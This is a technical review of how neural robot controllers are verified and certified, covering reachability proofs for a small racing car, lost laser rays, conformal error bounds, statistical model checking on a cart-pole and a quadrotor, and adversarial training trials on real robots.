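With a gain of 1, the corridor robot's offset from the centre line changes from x to x′ = 0.2x − v at each step, where v is the sensor error. If the robot starts within 10 cm of the centre line and the error never exceeds 5 cm, it is within 7 cm after one step and within 6.4 cm after two. The bound keeps shrinking towards 6.25 cm, so the robot never reaches walls 50 cm away.

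Nobody can compute the exact sets for a neural network and a car, so the software computes larger sets that are guaranteed to contain them, and the excess can build up. In the corridor, a crude program might bound the robot's own motion (±12 cm) and the command (±15 cm) separately, then add them. That gives ±27 cm after one step and ±64 cm after two, so the program can't rule out a collision, although the robot never strays beyond 10 cm. The excess comes from ignoring that the command always pushes against the same deviation. Taylor models avoid much of it by writing each quantity as a polynomial in the starting state plus a small interval for the remainder.

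A successful verification is therefore a proof about the model, but a failed one does not show that the policy is unsafe.

### The car and its laser

The car is an F1/10, a racing platform at one-tenth scale. It drives along a corridor 1.5 metres wide and takes a right-angle turn. Ten times a second, the policy receives the distances measured by 21 laser rays, spread over 230 degrees, and sets the steering angle to at most 15 degrees either way. The throttle is fixed. With the constants that Ivanov and colleagues measured, the speed v and heading θ follow

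$$\dot v = 1.633\,(2.4 - v), \qquad \dot\theta = \frac{v}{0.45}\tan\delta$$

where δ is the steering angle. The car approaches 2.4 metres per second. At that speed and full steering it turns by 82 degrees per second, so the corner takes little more than a second, or about eleven decisions. A few bad laser scans at the wrong moment can put it into a wall.

The laser model is purely geometric and leaves out sensor noise and reflections. If a wall is at distance d and a ray meets it at an angle φ from the perpendicular, the reading is d/cos φ, up to a maximum of 5 metres. For a wall 0.75 metres away, turning the car by one degree hardly changes the reading of a perpendicular ray, but it can increase the reading of a ray at 80 degrees from 4.32 to 4.79 metres. A small uncertainty in the heading therefore causes a large uncertainty in some readings, which makes it hard to keep the reachable sets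 small.

Ivanov and colleagues trained the policies in simulation with two reinforcement-learning algorithms. DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient) trains one network to estimate Q-values and another to choose the steering angle. TD3, a later version, uses two Q-value networks to make training more stable. They trained six policies with each algorithm, three with two layers of 64 units and three with two layers of 128. The reward penalized sharp steering on the straights, partly because smooth policies are easier to verify.

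### What the software proved

The property to prove was that the car never comes within 0.3 metres of a wall during a seven-second run, from any starting point in a 20 cm range across the corridor. Seven seconds is long enough for the car to reach full speed, take the turn and drive to about the middle of the next corridor.

Ivanov and colleagues used their own tool, Verisig, which handles networks built from tanh units, whose smooth curve is the solution of a simple differential equation. Verisig rewrites the network as a system of such equations and joins it to the car's equations, so that existing reachability software can process both together. The combination is a *hybrid system*, one that switches between sets of equations, in this case depending on which wall a ray hits. When the car's possible positions allow a ray to hit either of two walls, the software has to follow both cases,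 and the number of cases can grow exponentially with the number of rays.

To keep the sets small, Ivanov and colleagues split the 20 cm starting range into 40 pieces of 0.5 cm and verified each one. When verification failed, they tried pieces of 0.2 cm and then 0.1 cm, and they gave up after ten hours at the smallest size. In the 2019 paper, seven of the twelve policies passed, four did not finish, and the software crashed on one.

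Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2020) published a revised version under the same title, in which ten policies passed verification. The slowest policy to verify took 6.4 hours per piece on average, or about 255 hours of processor time in total. For each policy, less than a fifth of the verification time was spent on the network, and the rest on the car and the laser.

The certificates cover a small fraction of the 1,081 rays in a full sensor scan. With 41 rays, one policy passed on 98 of 100 pieces, and the software was still working on the other two after 24 hours. With 61 rays, no policy passed. Longer routes are a separate difficulty. In 2021, Ivanov and others addressed it by verifying one type of track segment at a time. They obtained a proof for any track built from five types of segment and validated it on a simulated car.

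### What happened on the real car

The real corridor had the same dimensions as the simulated one, but some of its surfaces reflected laser rays away, so the scanner registered open space there. Ivanov and colleagues checked the laser model with the car parked at a known position. More than 90% of the rays that returned were within 5 cm of the model's prediction. A lost ray causes a far larger error, making a wall 0.75 metres away appear to be 5 metres away.

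Each policy drove the car ten times with most of the reflective surfaces covered and ten times with them exposed. A run counted as safe if the car did not hit a wall. This is a weaker requirement than the verified 0.3-metre distance from the walls, but the model treats the car as a point, so the real car's width takes up part of that distance.

| Policy | Verified in 2019 | Verified in 2020 | Safe runs, covered | Safe runs, exposed |
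|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG 64, no. 1 | Yes | Yes | 9 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| DDPG 64, no. 2 | Yes | Yes | 9 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| DDPG 64, no. 3 | No | No | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| DDPG 128, no. 1 | No | Yes | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| DDPG 128, no. 2 | No | Yes | 7 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| DDPG 128, no. 3 | No | No | 9 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| TD3 64, no. 1 | Yes | Yes | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| TD3 64, no. 2 | Yes | Yes | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
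| TD3 64, no. 3 | Yes | Yes | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| TD3 128, no. 1 | Yes | Yes | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| TD3 128, no. 2 | Yes | Yes | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 (2020: 5 of 10) |
| TD3 128, no. 3 | No | Yes | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

The two versions of the paper differ on three verifications and on the exposed runs of one policy, so there are two sets of totals. The revised version does not explain the changes.

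| Group | Covered | Exposed |
|---|---|---|
| All twelve policies | 109 of 120 | 76 of 120 (2020: 72) |
| Verified in 2019 (seven) | 64 of 70 | 47 of 70 |
| Not verified in 2019 (five) | 45 of 50 | 29 of 50 |
| Verified in 2020 (ten) | 90 of 100 | 64 of 100 |
| Not verified in 2020 (two) | 19 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
| Trained with DDPG (six) | 54 of 60 | 22 of 60 |
| Trained with TD3 (six) | 55 of 60 | 54 of 60 (2020: 50) |

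With the surfaces covered, about 91% of all runs were safe. In the 2019 version, the rates were 91% for verified policies and 90% for unverified ones; in the 2020 version, they were 90% and 95%. These rates don't support Ivanov and colleagues' conclusion that the verification result in this setting is "strongly correlated with safe performance", because a correlation would require verified policies to do better than unverified ones. The covered runs do support the claim that when few rays are lost, the simulator models the car well enough that policies trained in it usually work.

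A verified policy should never hit a wall, but in the 2019 count, verified policies hit one in one out of six of the 70 runs with the covering in place. Ivanov and colleagues attribute the crashes to laser faults that the covering had not eliminated. If they are right, the proofs are correct but the real sensor did not behave as assumed.

With the surfaces exposed, 67% of the verified policies' runs were safe in the 2019 version, against 58% for the unverified policies. This is weak evidence because ten runs with the same policy share its flaws, so the sample is closer to twelve policies than to 120 independent runs. Seven policies chosen at random from the twelve would match or beat the verified policies' 47 safe runs about 38% of the time. In the 2020 version the difference is larger, but only two policies remain unverified, and ten policies chosen at random would do at least as well as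 the verified ten about 20% of the time.

The training algorithm explains much more. In the 2019 figures, each of the six TD3 policies was safe in nine of ten exposed runs, and no DDPG policy was safe in more than eight. A random split into two groups of six would separate the policies this completely once in 924 times. Five of the seven policies verified in 2019 were trained with TD3, so comparing verified with unverified policies is partly comparing TD3 with DDPG. Among the DDPG policies, those verified in 2019 were safe in 2 of 20 exposed runs and the unverified ones in 20 of 40. Under the 2020 labels, the verified DDPG policies were safe in 14 of 40 runs and the unverified ones in 8 of 20. Neither comparison suggests that verification predicted safety, though with so few policies a modest benefit could easily go unnoticed.

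The first two rows of the results table matter most to an engineer. Both policies had a proof of safety in either version of the paper, and each was safe in nine of ten runs with the surfaces covered. Exposing the surfaces changed only the rate of lost laser rays, but the policies then crashed in 18 of 20 runs.

Ivanov and colleagues suggest that difficulty in verifying a policy is a warning sign, because a policy that passes only when the starting range is cut into smaller pieces is probably more sensitive to its inputs. The 2019 figures fit this very well. The five policies that passed with 0.5 cm pieces all scored nine out of ten with exposed surfaces, while the two that needed 0.2 cm pieces scored zero and two. The 2020 version weakens the pattern, because the policy that scored two now passes with 0.5 cm pieces. The idea is still reasonable, but it needs to be tested on other policies.

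### Reproducing the crashes in simulation

Ivanov and colleagues reproduced the crashes in simulation, so the crashes were not due to chance. They tested four of the policies with five laser rays removed at random around the corner. The two DDPG policies, which had performed badly on the car, crashed often, while the two TD3 policies mostly avoided crashing.

Ivanov and colleagues reproduced the fault but report that they could not train a policy that was robust to lost rays, even with common sim-to-real practices such as random starting conditions and measurement noise. They attribute the difficulty to the size of the error. A network trained with noise of a few centimetres learns little about handling a ray that is wrong by 4 metres. They suggest networks with memory as one possible solution, since a wall that was there a tenth of a second ago is probably still there.

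Waite, Robey and colleagues (2023), in *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems*, tried to fix the simulator instead. They kept the geometric laser model and added a noise model learned from 115 recorded runs of the real car. The noise model is a classifier that predicts which rays are lost, given the car's position, its heading and the ideal scan. Lost rays get the maximum reading, and the others keep their ideal values. A network that outputs distances would handle lost rays badly, because its continuous output would pass through all the values between 0.75 and 5 metres.

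The recordings contained only laser scans, so Waite and colleagues estimated the car's positions with a particle filter, which tracks many possible positions and keeps the ones that best fit the scans. The filter relies on the same ideal laser model, so its estimates may be worst where many rays are missing. The researchers then marked a ray as lost if its recorded distance differed from the distance the ideal model predicted by more than a threshold.

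The classifier that Waite and colleagues later used for verification got all 21 rays right in 87% of scans, and the largest one they trained did so in 100%. Both figures come from the training data, because they considered 115 runs too few to set some aside for testing. As a more independent check, they drove the simulated car with each policy and compared its share of safe runs with the real car's. The table shows their results alongside those from the simpler test with five missing rays.

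| Policy | Real car, exposed | Five random rays missing | Learned noise model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG 64, no. 1 | 0% | 24% | 16% |
| DDPG 128, no. 2 | 40% | 51% | 88% |
| TD3 64, no. 1 | 90% | 75% | 64% |
| TD3 128, no. 1 | 90% | 83% | 95% |

Across all twelve policies, the learned model's safe rate differs from the real one by 15 percentage points on average. The model separates most of the good policies from the bad ones, which the ideal laser model could not do. But it is badly wrong about DDPG 128 no. 2, predicting a safe rate of 88% when only four of ten real runs were safe. If the true rate were 88%, four or fewer safe runs out of ten would occur about once in 2,500 experiments. Classifiers of every size had the same error, including the one that reproduced all the recorded scans, so a larger network would not have fixed it. For TD3 128 no. 2, Waite and colleagues list a real safe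 rate of 90%, as in the 2019 paper. If the 2020 figure of 50% is correct, the model's 98% is a second large error.

For these four policies, the learned model was no more accurate than deleting five rays. Its advantage is that it specifies which rays disappear at each position, which a verification tool can use.

### Verifying the repaired system

Waite and colleagues also trained a *denoiser*, a small network that estimates the ideal scan from one with missing rays. The unchanged steering policy then receives this estimate. The navigation challenge and the assembly study used similar repairs.

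Waite and colleagues then used Verisig to verify the whole chain: the car, the ideal laser, the noise model, the denoiser and one policy, TD3 64 no. 2. The proof shows that the simulated car takes the turn without crashing from anywhere in a 20 cm starting range. The noise classifier adds cases to follow, because in some positions Verisig cannot determine whether a ray is lost, so they had to split the range into 8,236 pieces. Each piece took three hours on average, for a total of nearly three years of processor time. Verifying the same policy with only the ideal laser had taken about 90 hours.

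Unlike the old certificate, the new one covers the fault that caused the crashes, but it still has gaps. It assumes that the car starts pointing exactly along the corridor, so a car that starts one degree off is outside the proof. More seriously, it covers only the lost rays that the classifier predicts, and the classifier was wrong about at least one ray in 13% of the recorded scans. In some of those scans, the predicted and real rays led to steering commands that differed by the full 30 degrees. Waite and colleagues chose a policy that had already been safe in nine of ten exposed runs, so even a successful trial could have shown little improvement. DDPG 64 no. 1, which crashed ten times, would have been more informative.

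They did not run the repaired system on the car, and list such a trial as future work. The evidence for the denoiser is therefore a proof about a simulated closed loop, with a sensor model fitted to real data. (Waite and colleagues also write that the earlier study had verified all twelve policies, which neither version of it supports.)

Any learned sensor model may leave out observations that the real sensor produces. Instead of learning a camera model, Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025) calculate how far each pixel can change as separate objects in the scene move or rotate (*Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*). Their reachable sets provably contain every state that the scene's geometry allows, but they tested the method only on simulated tasks such as pole balancing. Geometry alone would not be enough for the car, because whether a ray returns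 also depends on the wall's material.

### Bounding the perception error by region

Another approach uses a perception network to turn the scan into a few numbers, such as the car's distance from its planned path. The verification then requires only a limit on the error in those numbers, not a model of individual rays or pixels. Conformal prediction, used above for safety filters, can estimate this limit from recorded runs. But a single limit has to cover the worst part of the route. If the error is 2 cm on the straight and 20 cm at the corner, a limit of 20 cm everywhere makes the reachable sets grow large long before the car gets to the corner.

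Waite, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems*, therefore calculate a separate limit for each region of the state space:

1. Record many runs with both the true states and the network's estimates.
2. Divide the state space into M regions. A search algorithm chooses the boundaries, favouring small limits in regions that the robot visits often and early in the run.
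3. In each region, take the largest error from each recorded run, and use conformal prediction to find a limit η_i that a new run exceeds there with probability at most α_i.
4. Compute the reachable sets, allowing an error of up to η_i whenever the state may be in region i.

The chance that a new run breaks the limit in at least one region is no more than the sum of the separate chances. If the α_i add up to α, then

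$$\Pr\big[\text{the state stays inside the reachable sets for the whole run}\big] \;\ge\; 1-\alpha$$

With α = 0.05, the probability of a crash in the model over a complete run is at most 5% if none of the reachable sets touches a wall.

Using more regions requires more data. If seven regions share the 5% equally, each may fail in only 0.7% of runs, so setting each limit takes at least 139 runs instead of 19.

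The 2025 study tests the method on *mountain car*, a simulated task in which a weak car has to rock back and forth in a valley to climb out. A network estimates the car's position from an image. Waite and colleagues trained it on images with varying contrast and then added blur, which was absent from the training images. A single error limit for all positions gave reachable sets up to 0.94 wide, more than half of the 1.8 units the car can travel. Dividing the positions into seven regions, each with its own limit, reduced the maximum width to 0.115. An earlier method, which sets a separate limit for each time step, gave a maximum of 0.225.

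*Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to several state variables and returns to the racing car. The perception system now uses a network and a particle filter to estimate the car's distance and heading error relative to a planned path. A simple rule then steers the car fully left or fully right. This makes verification hard because the software has to trace the results of both commands whenever the error limit leaves the direction of the deviation in doubt. To keep this manageable, Geng and colleagues merge similar cases once there are more than 300.

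They generated 4,000 five-second runs. They used 1,000 to choose the regions, another 1,000 to set the limits, and the remaining 2,000 for testing.

| | Nine regions | Best result with limits by time step |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest verified distance from a wall | 20.95 cm | 19.99 cm |
| Total area of the reachable sets | 2.456 m² | 2.469 m² |
| Test runs within the error limits | 97.5% | 94.7% or 94.6% |
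| Computing time | 212 hours | 198 or 196 hours |

(The right-hand column combines two versions of the older method, one with the better distance and one with the smaller area.)

The gain on this task is about a centimetre, far less than in the mountain car. Merging has a larger effect. With at most 25 cases instead of 300, the calculation took 49 hours, but the verified distance shrank to 9 cm. With at most 100 cases, it took 109 hours and the verified distance was the same as with 300.

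The verified 21 cm would not satisfy the original study's 30 cm requirement, though the policies differ too much for a fair comparison. All of these numbers come from simulated runs. Geng and colleagues report no trials on the real car and do not mention lost rays when describing the simulated scans. The guarantee therefore applies to a simulated closed loop, as Verisig's original proofs did, although runs could in principle be recorded on a real robot.

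### What the 95% depends on

Like the conformal bounds for safety filters, this guarantee holds only if the next run is drawn from the same distribution of starting positions and perception errors as the recorded runs. The car must also move as the equations predict, which in the racing example means it must not slip.

The F1/10 trials show what can happen when the source changes. If an engineer had recorded runs in the covered corridor, the error limits would have been small, and the method could have produced a valid 95% guarantee for that corridor. Uncovering the surfaces would have changed the errors without changing the policy, so the guarantee would no longer have applied. For DDPG 64 no. 1, the share of safe runs fell from 90% to zero. Recording in the exposed corridor would have avoided relying on a guarantee that didn't apply, but the limits would then have had to include the lost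 rays. They might well have been too large for the software to prove anything, which would have been the correct result for that policy.

The policy can also change the errors. If a policy takes the corner more tightly, the car's laser rays hit the walls from different positions and angles, and the car may lose rays that it never lost in the recorded runs. Waite and colleagues require all the recorded runs to come from the policy they verify, so an engineer who retrains the policy, or adds a denoiser or safety filter to the loop, has to record new runs.

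On real hardware, this takes many runs. The F1/10 study has only ten per policy in each condition, which can support a limit with a guarantee of at most 91%, even with a single region. Pooling the 115 recorded runs would not help, because they come from twelve policies that drove differently. The recordings also lack the car's true positions, which the calibration requires.

Waite, Geng and colleagues suggest future work on calibrating with runs from a different policy and on transferring a guarantee from a simulator or laboratory to the deployed robot.

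## Real-robot comparisons of noise training, robust training and certification

The F1/10 trials compared verified with unverified policies on a real car, but they did not compare training with and without sensor noise. Curcio and colleagues made that comparison in August 2026 on a cart that balances a pole and a four-rotor drone (quadrotor). They trained one policy on exact observations and another on noisy ones, certified both in simulation and ran both on hardware.

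### Statistical model checking

Certifying a policy from random simulated runs is a form of statistical model checking, which Legay and Delahaye (2010) survey in *Statistical Model Checking*. It requires only a simulator, not equations for the network or the robot.

The earlier example used 299 runs without a failure to limit the failure probability to 1% with 95% confidence. For a limit of ε and a confidence of 1 − δ, the number of runs N must satisfy (1 − ε)^N ≤ δ, or

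$$N \ge \frac{\ln \delta}{\ln(1-\varepsilon)}$$

For ε = δ = 1%, this gives 459 runs. If all 459 succeed, the failure probability is at most 1%, with 99% confidence. The number of runs is the same for a cart with four state variables and a quadrotor with twelve, but certifying a failure rate of at most one in 100,000 with the same confidence takes about 460,000 runs. A 1% failure rate is also high for a machine in regular use, since it means a 63% chance of at least one failure in 100 flights.

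In *SMC-ES*, Curcio, Mancini and Tronci (2026) developed the combination of training and checking that the August study builds on. They report that their policies pass only after well over 1,000 successful runs in a row. Requiring this many runs helps because the method tests a new candidate after every failure, and each test gives an unsafe policy another chance to pass by luck. With 459 runs per test, the chance that an unsafe policy passes could reach almost 10% after ten tests, while with 1,000 runs per test it would stay below 0.5% even after 100 tests.

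They also applied the safety part of the test to 25 published policies for four simulated walking robots, and 19 failed. When they trained and certified their own policies with 1% noise on observations and actions, the guaranteed minimum return was 10% to 27% lower than without noise, depending on the robot.

### Training, checking and enlarging the operating region

A certificate of this kind applies to a stated set of starting states. Curcio and colleagues begin with a small set and enlarge it as the policy improves:

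1. From an approximate linear model of the robot, compute a linear controller and an ellipsoid of starting states. In that model, the controller provably stays within the safety limits from any of these states.
2. Train a neural network on starting states from the ellipsoid with an *evolution strategy*. The algorithm makes a random change to the network's weights and also tries the opposite change. It runs both versions in the simulator and moves the weights towards the better one.
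3. Test the network on new random runs. Add any failed runs to the training set and train again.
4. When the network passes, stretch the ellipsoid along one axis and repeat the training and testing. If no network passes for the larger region, go back to the last certified one and stop stretching that axis.

The process ends when no axis can be stretched further. It produces a policy, an operating region and a guaranteed minimum return, with ε and δ both set to 1%. The safety limits include keeping the cart within 35 cm of the centre and the pole within 46 degrees of upright.

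The final region was 6.14 times as large as the initial one for the cart and 224 times as large for the quadrotor. If these figures are ratios of volumes, both correspond to stretching each axis by about 57% on average, and most of the difference between them comes from the quadrotor having more state variables.

For the noise-trained policy, the simulator multiplied the observations by 1 + w, where w is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 5%. It also added noise to the commands, at 1% of the physical limits. The method checks each policy under the disturbances used in its training, so the clean-trained policy's certificate covers only noise-free runs.

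The table shows the share of simulated runs that broke a safety limit, starting from the initial region and then from the enlarged one. The comparison policies were all trained using soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, with domain randomisation.

| Policy | Cart and pole | Quadrotor |
|---|---|---|
| Evolution strategy, clean-trained | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| Evolution strategy, noise-trained | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
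| SAC | 13.7% / 20.2% | 8.6% / 18.7% |
| SAC with a reward for stability | 2.6% / 7.2% | 5.3% / 15.0% |
| SAC with a penalty for breaking limits | 2.6% / 7.1% | 47.6% / 54.1% |
| SAC correcting a linear controller | 5.0% / 8.4% | 14.6% / 40.7% |

Computing effort may explain part of the gap. The evolution strategy ran on up to 1,000 processor cores for 1.5 to 31.5 hours, while each SAC policy trained on one core for about 4 hours (cart) or 10 hours (quadrotor). The evolution strategy, unlike SAC, also trained on the runs that had failed the test.

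### The real cart and pole

On the hardware, Curcio and colleagues compared the two certified networks with the linear controller from step 1. Each run lasted 20 seconds, at 50 steps a second. In some runs, a powerful fan blew on the apparatus. The table gives the controllers' settling times, converted to seconds.

| Starting distance from the centre | Fan | Linear controller | Clean-trained | Noise-trained |
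|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 m | Off | 19.1 | 15.4 | 1.2 |
| 0.20 m | Off | 20.0 | 14.0 | 1.4 |
| 0.28 m | Off | 19.3 | 18.8 | 1.7 |
| 0.10 m | On | 18.4 | 18.2 | 1.4 |
| 0.20 m | On | 19.4 | 19.0 | 1.7 |
| 0.28 m | On | 2.4 | 20.0 | 1.2 |

The clean-trained policy took 770 steps to settle from 0.10 metres without the fan, while the noise-trained one took 58. Both had passed certification, and their guaranteed minimum returns in simulation differed by less than 2%, so the certificates did not indicate how differently the policies would perform on the real machine.

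Settling time makes the difference look larger than it was. In that run, the cart's average position error was 8 mm with the clean-trained policy and 4 mm with the noise-trained one. With the fan on, from the same start, the errors were 28 mm with the clean-trained policy and 31 mm with the noise-trained one, so noise training did not improve accuracy. It did make the error steadier, which varied by about 5 mm compared with 15 mm for the clean-trained policy. The noise-trained policy apparently held the cart almost still a few centimetres off target, while the clean-trained policy kept moving it back and forth. Neither policy dropped the pole in these runs.

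Curcio and colleagues also tested the policies from the first training stage, which had been certified for the small initial region. The clean-trained policy could not stabilise the real pole, while the noise-trained policy could, though less steadily than its final version. This is the study's clearest evidence for noise training, because both policies were certified and only one worked. The clean-trained policy's failure does not necessarily contradict its certificate, which covered only starts inside the small region in a noise-free simulator.

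Curcio and colleagues conclude that a larger certified region is essential for transfer and that its size indicates whether a policy is ready for the robot. But the final policies had also trained for longer and on more failures, so the larger region may not be why they performed better. The two final policies performed very differently on the real cart, although both had passed the test on the same enlarged region.

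### The real quadrotor

The quadrotor flew between waypoints in an indoor cage measuring 4 by 4 by 2.5 metres. Before the flights, Curcio and colleagues ran the two networks and the linear controller in Gazebo, a simulator that the drone's manufacturer had set up to resemble the real machine. All three performed about equally well there.

On the real drone, the noise-trained policy flew the smoothest path and had the lowest average tracking error, with and without the fan. The clean-trained policy finished faster but flew more aggressively and strayed further from the path. The linear controller was slower than both networks, and it failed when the fan was on.

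That controller had the strongest certificate of the three, a mathematical proof that allowed no failures. But the proof covered only a linear model without wind, so the failure does not contradict it. The networks kept flying with only a statistical certificate from a nonlinear simulator, so the realism of the model mattered more here than the strength of the guarantee.

These flights provide little evidence about sensor noise, because a motion-capture system supplied the drone's state. The main differences between simulation and reality were in the drone's motion and the wind. Curcio and colleagues also tested only certified policies on the real drone, so their experiment, unlike the F1/10 trials, can't show whether certified policies do better than uncertified ones. A SAC policy that broke a limit in 5% of simulated runs might have flown the real drone without problems.

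### What the added noise could have taught

The noise-trained policies were trained with noise on their commands as well as their observations, and no trial separates the two effects. The observation noise multiplied the reading, so it shrank as the reading approached zero. Its standard deviation was 14 mm at 28 cm from the centre and 0.5 mm at 1 cm, and the angle reading had no noise when the pole was perfectly upright. A real sensor's jitter usually remains when the true value is zero, and so does a constant offset.

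The corridor robot shows how much this matters. With multiplicative noise of relative size ν, each step multiplies the average squared deviation by

$$(a-K)^2+\nu^2K^2$$

which is smallest at K = a/(1 + ν²). For a = 1.2 and ν = 5%, the best gain is 1.197, almost the same as the 1.2 that is best without noise. Ordinary additive sensor noise would lower it to 0.37. Noise on the commands does not change the best gain, because it disturbs the robot equally whatever the policy does. In the corridor, then, neither kind of noise in the August study would teach a policy to respond more gently to its sensors.

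The real noise-trained policies did behave more smoothly, so something else in the training probably helped. Noise on the commands may have kept the simulated pole from ever coming to rest, forcing the policy to practise small corrections near the balance point. A real machine constantly needs these corrections, but a clean-trained policy rarely has to make them in simulation. The multiplicative noise may also have acted like a random change in motor strength, since multiplying the input of a linear policy by 1.05 has the same effect as making the motor 5% stronger. Venkataraman and Seiler found that such variation widens a controller's margins.

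Under either explanation, the August trials would be good evidence for training with disturbances but weak evidence about noisy sensors. The assembly study added a known offset to the observations, but none of the August trials did. Such a test would be valuable because a policy that responds gently to random noise can be the worse choice when the error is constant.

### Certified policies that crashed

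A follow-up in October 2026 produced clearer failures. In *Micro Neural Policies for Safe Real-Time Robotic Control*, Cao, Curcio and colleagues (2026) used the same training and certification to find networks small enough for a cheap microcontroller, the smallest with two hidden layers of two units each. They trained all the evolution-strategy policies with the same noise as before, at 50 and 100 steps a second. Some policies issued commands directly, and others added a learned correction to a fixed linear controller.

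The correcting policies did better in simulation. All ten correcting policies for the quadrotor passed certification, compared with seven of the ten direct ones, and on average the correcting policies had larger certified regions and higher guaranteed returns. They also did better in the manufacturer's simulator. On the real quadrotor, the best direct policy completed the course, but the best correcting policy crashed at both control rates. If the certified limit of 1% had carried over to the robot, the probability of two crashes in two flights would have been at most one in 10,000.

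Cao and colleagues blame these policies' linear controller, which relied on an approximate model of the drone. Training had tuned its corrections to a simulated drone that differed from the real one. Random noise did not expose the weakness because it averages to zero, while a model error pushes in the same direction every time. They accept that such a bias can invalidate the guarantees on the real robot. The result also counts against using the size of the certified region to decide whether a policy is ready.

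Some certified policies also performed poorly on the real cart. From a start 28 cm off centre, one certified SAC policy was severely unstable, and certified SAC policies that corrected a linear controller kept oscillating. Their certificates covered only the initial region, which may not include that start. The evolution-strategy policies that corrected a linear controller had certificates for an enlarged region, but one of them also oscillated continuously when run at 100 steps a second. Only the direct evolution-strategy policies balanced the pole steadily at both rates.

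### Provable robustness on a robot that follows people

In these studies, certification itself did not require the policy to become less sensitive to its observations. Older work tested whether training a network to resist worst-case errors makes a real robot perform better. In *adversarial training*, the learner searches for the most harmful small change to each training input and trains on the changed input. In *Adversarial Training is Not Ready for Robot Learning*, Lechner, Hasani and colleagues (2021) tried this on a four-wheeled robot that follows a person from about a metre away.

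One network used camera images to recognise the gestures that switch the robot on and off. Another received 541 laser distances and chose one of seven movements, such as "stay" or "left forward". Both learned from labelled examples rather than by reinforcement learning. For the laser network, the researchers used computed bounds during training to guarantee that it would never choose to move forward when the scan showed an object within 20 cm. They tried three increasingly strict versions of this requirement and tested every network in seven situations.

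| Training of the laser network | Scans that must never lead to forward movement | Accuracy on held-out scans | Situations completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | No requirement | 85% | 7 of 7 |
| Level 1 | Three neighbouring rays within 20 cm, all others within 3 m | 77% | 5 of 7 |
| Level 2 | One ray within 20 cm, all others within 3 m | 73% | 4 of 7 |
| Level 3 | One ray within 20 cm, all others within 4 m | 53% | 0 of 7 |

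The standard network completed all seven test situations, but the researchers could construct a scan that made it drive forward with a large object 10 cm ahead. The certified networks were immune to this attack but completed fewer situations. The level 1 network failed to get around boxes and through a narrow hallway, as did the stricter networks. Seven situations are a small test, but the decline at each level and the complete failure at level 3 are unlikely to be due to chance.

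The camera network showed the same pattern. Lechner and colleagues trained networks against an adversary that could change each colour value by 0, 1 or 2 steps out of 255. Over the seven situations, these networks misread 2, 2 and 18 gestures respectively. The two-step network lost a lot of accuracy for very little protection, since a person can't see a change that small.

Nobody attacked the robot during these trials, so they measured how much performance it lost by being robust, but not how much the robustness would help under attack. The laser certificate also doesn't guarantee that the robot never drives into an obstacle. It applies only when all the other rays read at most 3 or 4 metres, which excludes scans in a large room and scans where a lost ray counts as a long distance. If the rays that should hit the obstacle are lost, as happened with the F1/10 car, the network's input contains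 no sign of the obstacle.

### Larger networks and a smaller loss

In *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning*, Lechner, Amini and colleagues (2022) tested whether newer methods had improved the tradeoff between robustness and accuracy. They trained 456 models across three tasks, which were the same gesture and laser tasks plus driving in a simulator built from real road recordings.

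In the driving tests, most networks with standard training completed all 200 runs in the summer and winter conditions they had trained on. No network with strong adversarial training drove safely. Adversarial training also caused more crashes in autumn and at night, which were missing from the training data. Robustness to tiny worst-case changes in an image did not help with a large, ordinary change in the scene.

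In the laser task, wider networks regained a few percentage points of accuracy. The best standard network reached about 86%. The best certified network reached 79%, below the 80% that the researchers regarded as the minimum for acceptable behaviour, based on the earlier robot trials.

The gesture results were more encouraging. The table compares accuracy on new, unaltered images with accuracy on validation images under attacks of up to eight colour steps.

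| Network and training | New images | Attacked images |
|---|---|---|
| Small vision transformer, standard | 94% | 1% |
| Large vision transformer, standard | 86% | 21% |
| Large vision transformer, adversarial training with altered weights | 89% | 90% |

A *vision transformer* processes an image as a sequence of small patches. The last row also uses *adversarial weight perturbation*, which makes harmful changes to the network's weights as well as its inputs during training. This combination raised the large network's accuracy on both kinds of image, but that network still made almost twice as many errors on new images as the small standard network.

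Lechner and colleagues concluded that the lost accuracy still outweighed the gain in robustness by an order of magnitude. This fits the driving and laser results, but not the best gesture network, which lost about 5 percentage points of accuracy and became almost fully resistant to the attack. Whether that is a good trade depends on how often the robot encounters errors like those the attack produces. The 2022 study used accuracy and simulated driving as substitutes for running its networks on a robot.

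### Adversarial training on robots since 2025

More recent hardware trials contradict the broad claim that adversarial training makes robots worse. In *Learning Robust Motion Skills via Critical Adversarial Attacks for Humanoid Robots*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025) trained a walking policy for the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot that maps the ground with a laser scanner. They alternated between training the policy and training an attacker network, which could alter the robot's joint readings, its map of the ground, its commands and the strength of its motors. Training penalized the attacker for each attack, so it learned to attack only at vulnerable moments, such as the robot's first step onto a staircase.

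The comparison policy trained with random disturbances of the same kinds and maximum sizes. Each policy attempted each terrain 20 times on the real robot.

| Terrain | Random disturbances | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Slopes | 55% | 90% |
| Stairs | 45% | 85% |
| Gravel | 70% | 90% |
| Sand | 70% | 90% |
| Grass | 80% | 95% |

Overall, the adversarially trained policy succeeded in 90 of 100 attempts, and the comparison policy succeeded in 64. In a separate test, another policy trained with the same adversarial method completed a 48-second dance, while the comparison policy lost balance after 26 seconds.

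In simulation, training against an attacker that attacked at every step produced an overcautious policy. Without any disturbance, this policy did worse than the one trained with random disturbances, a loss similar to the one Lechner and colleagues measured. Training against the selective attacker avoided most of that loss.

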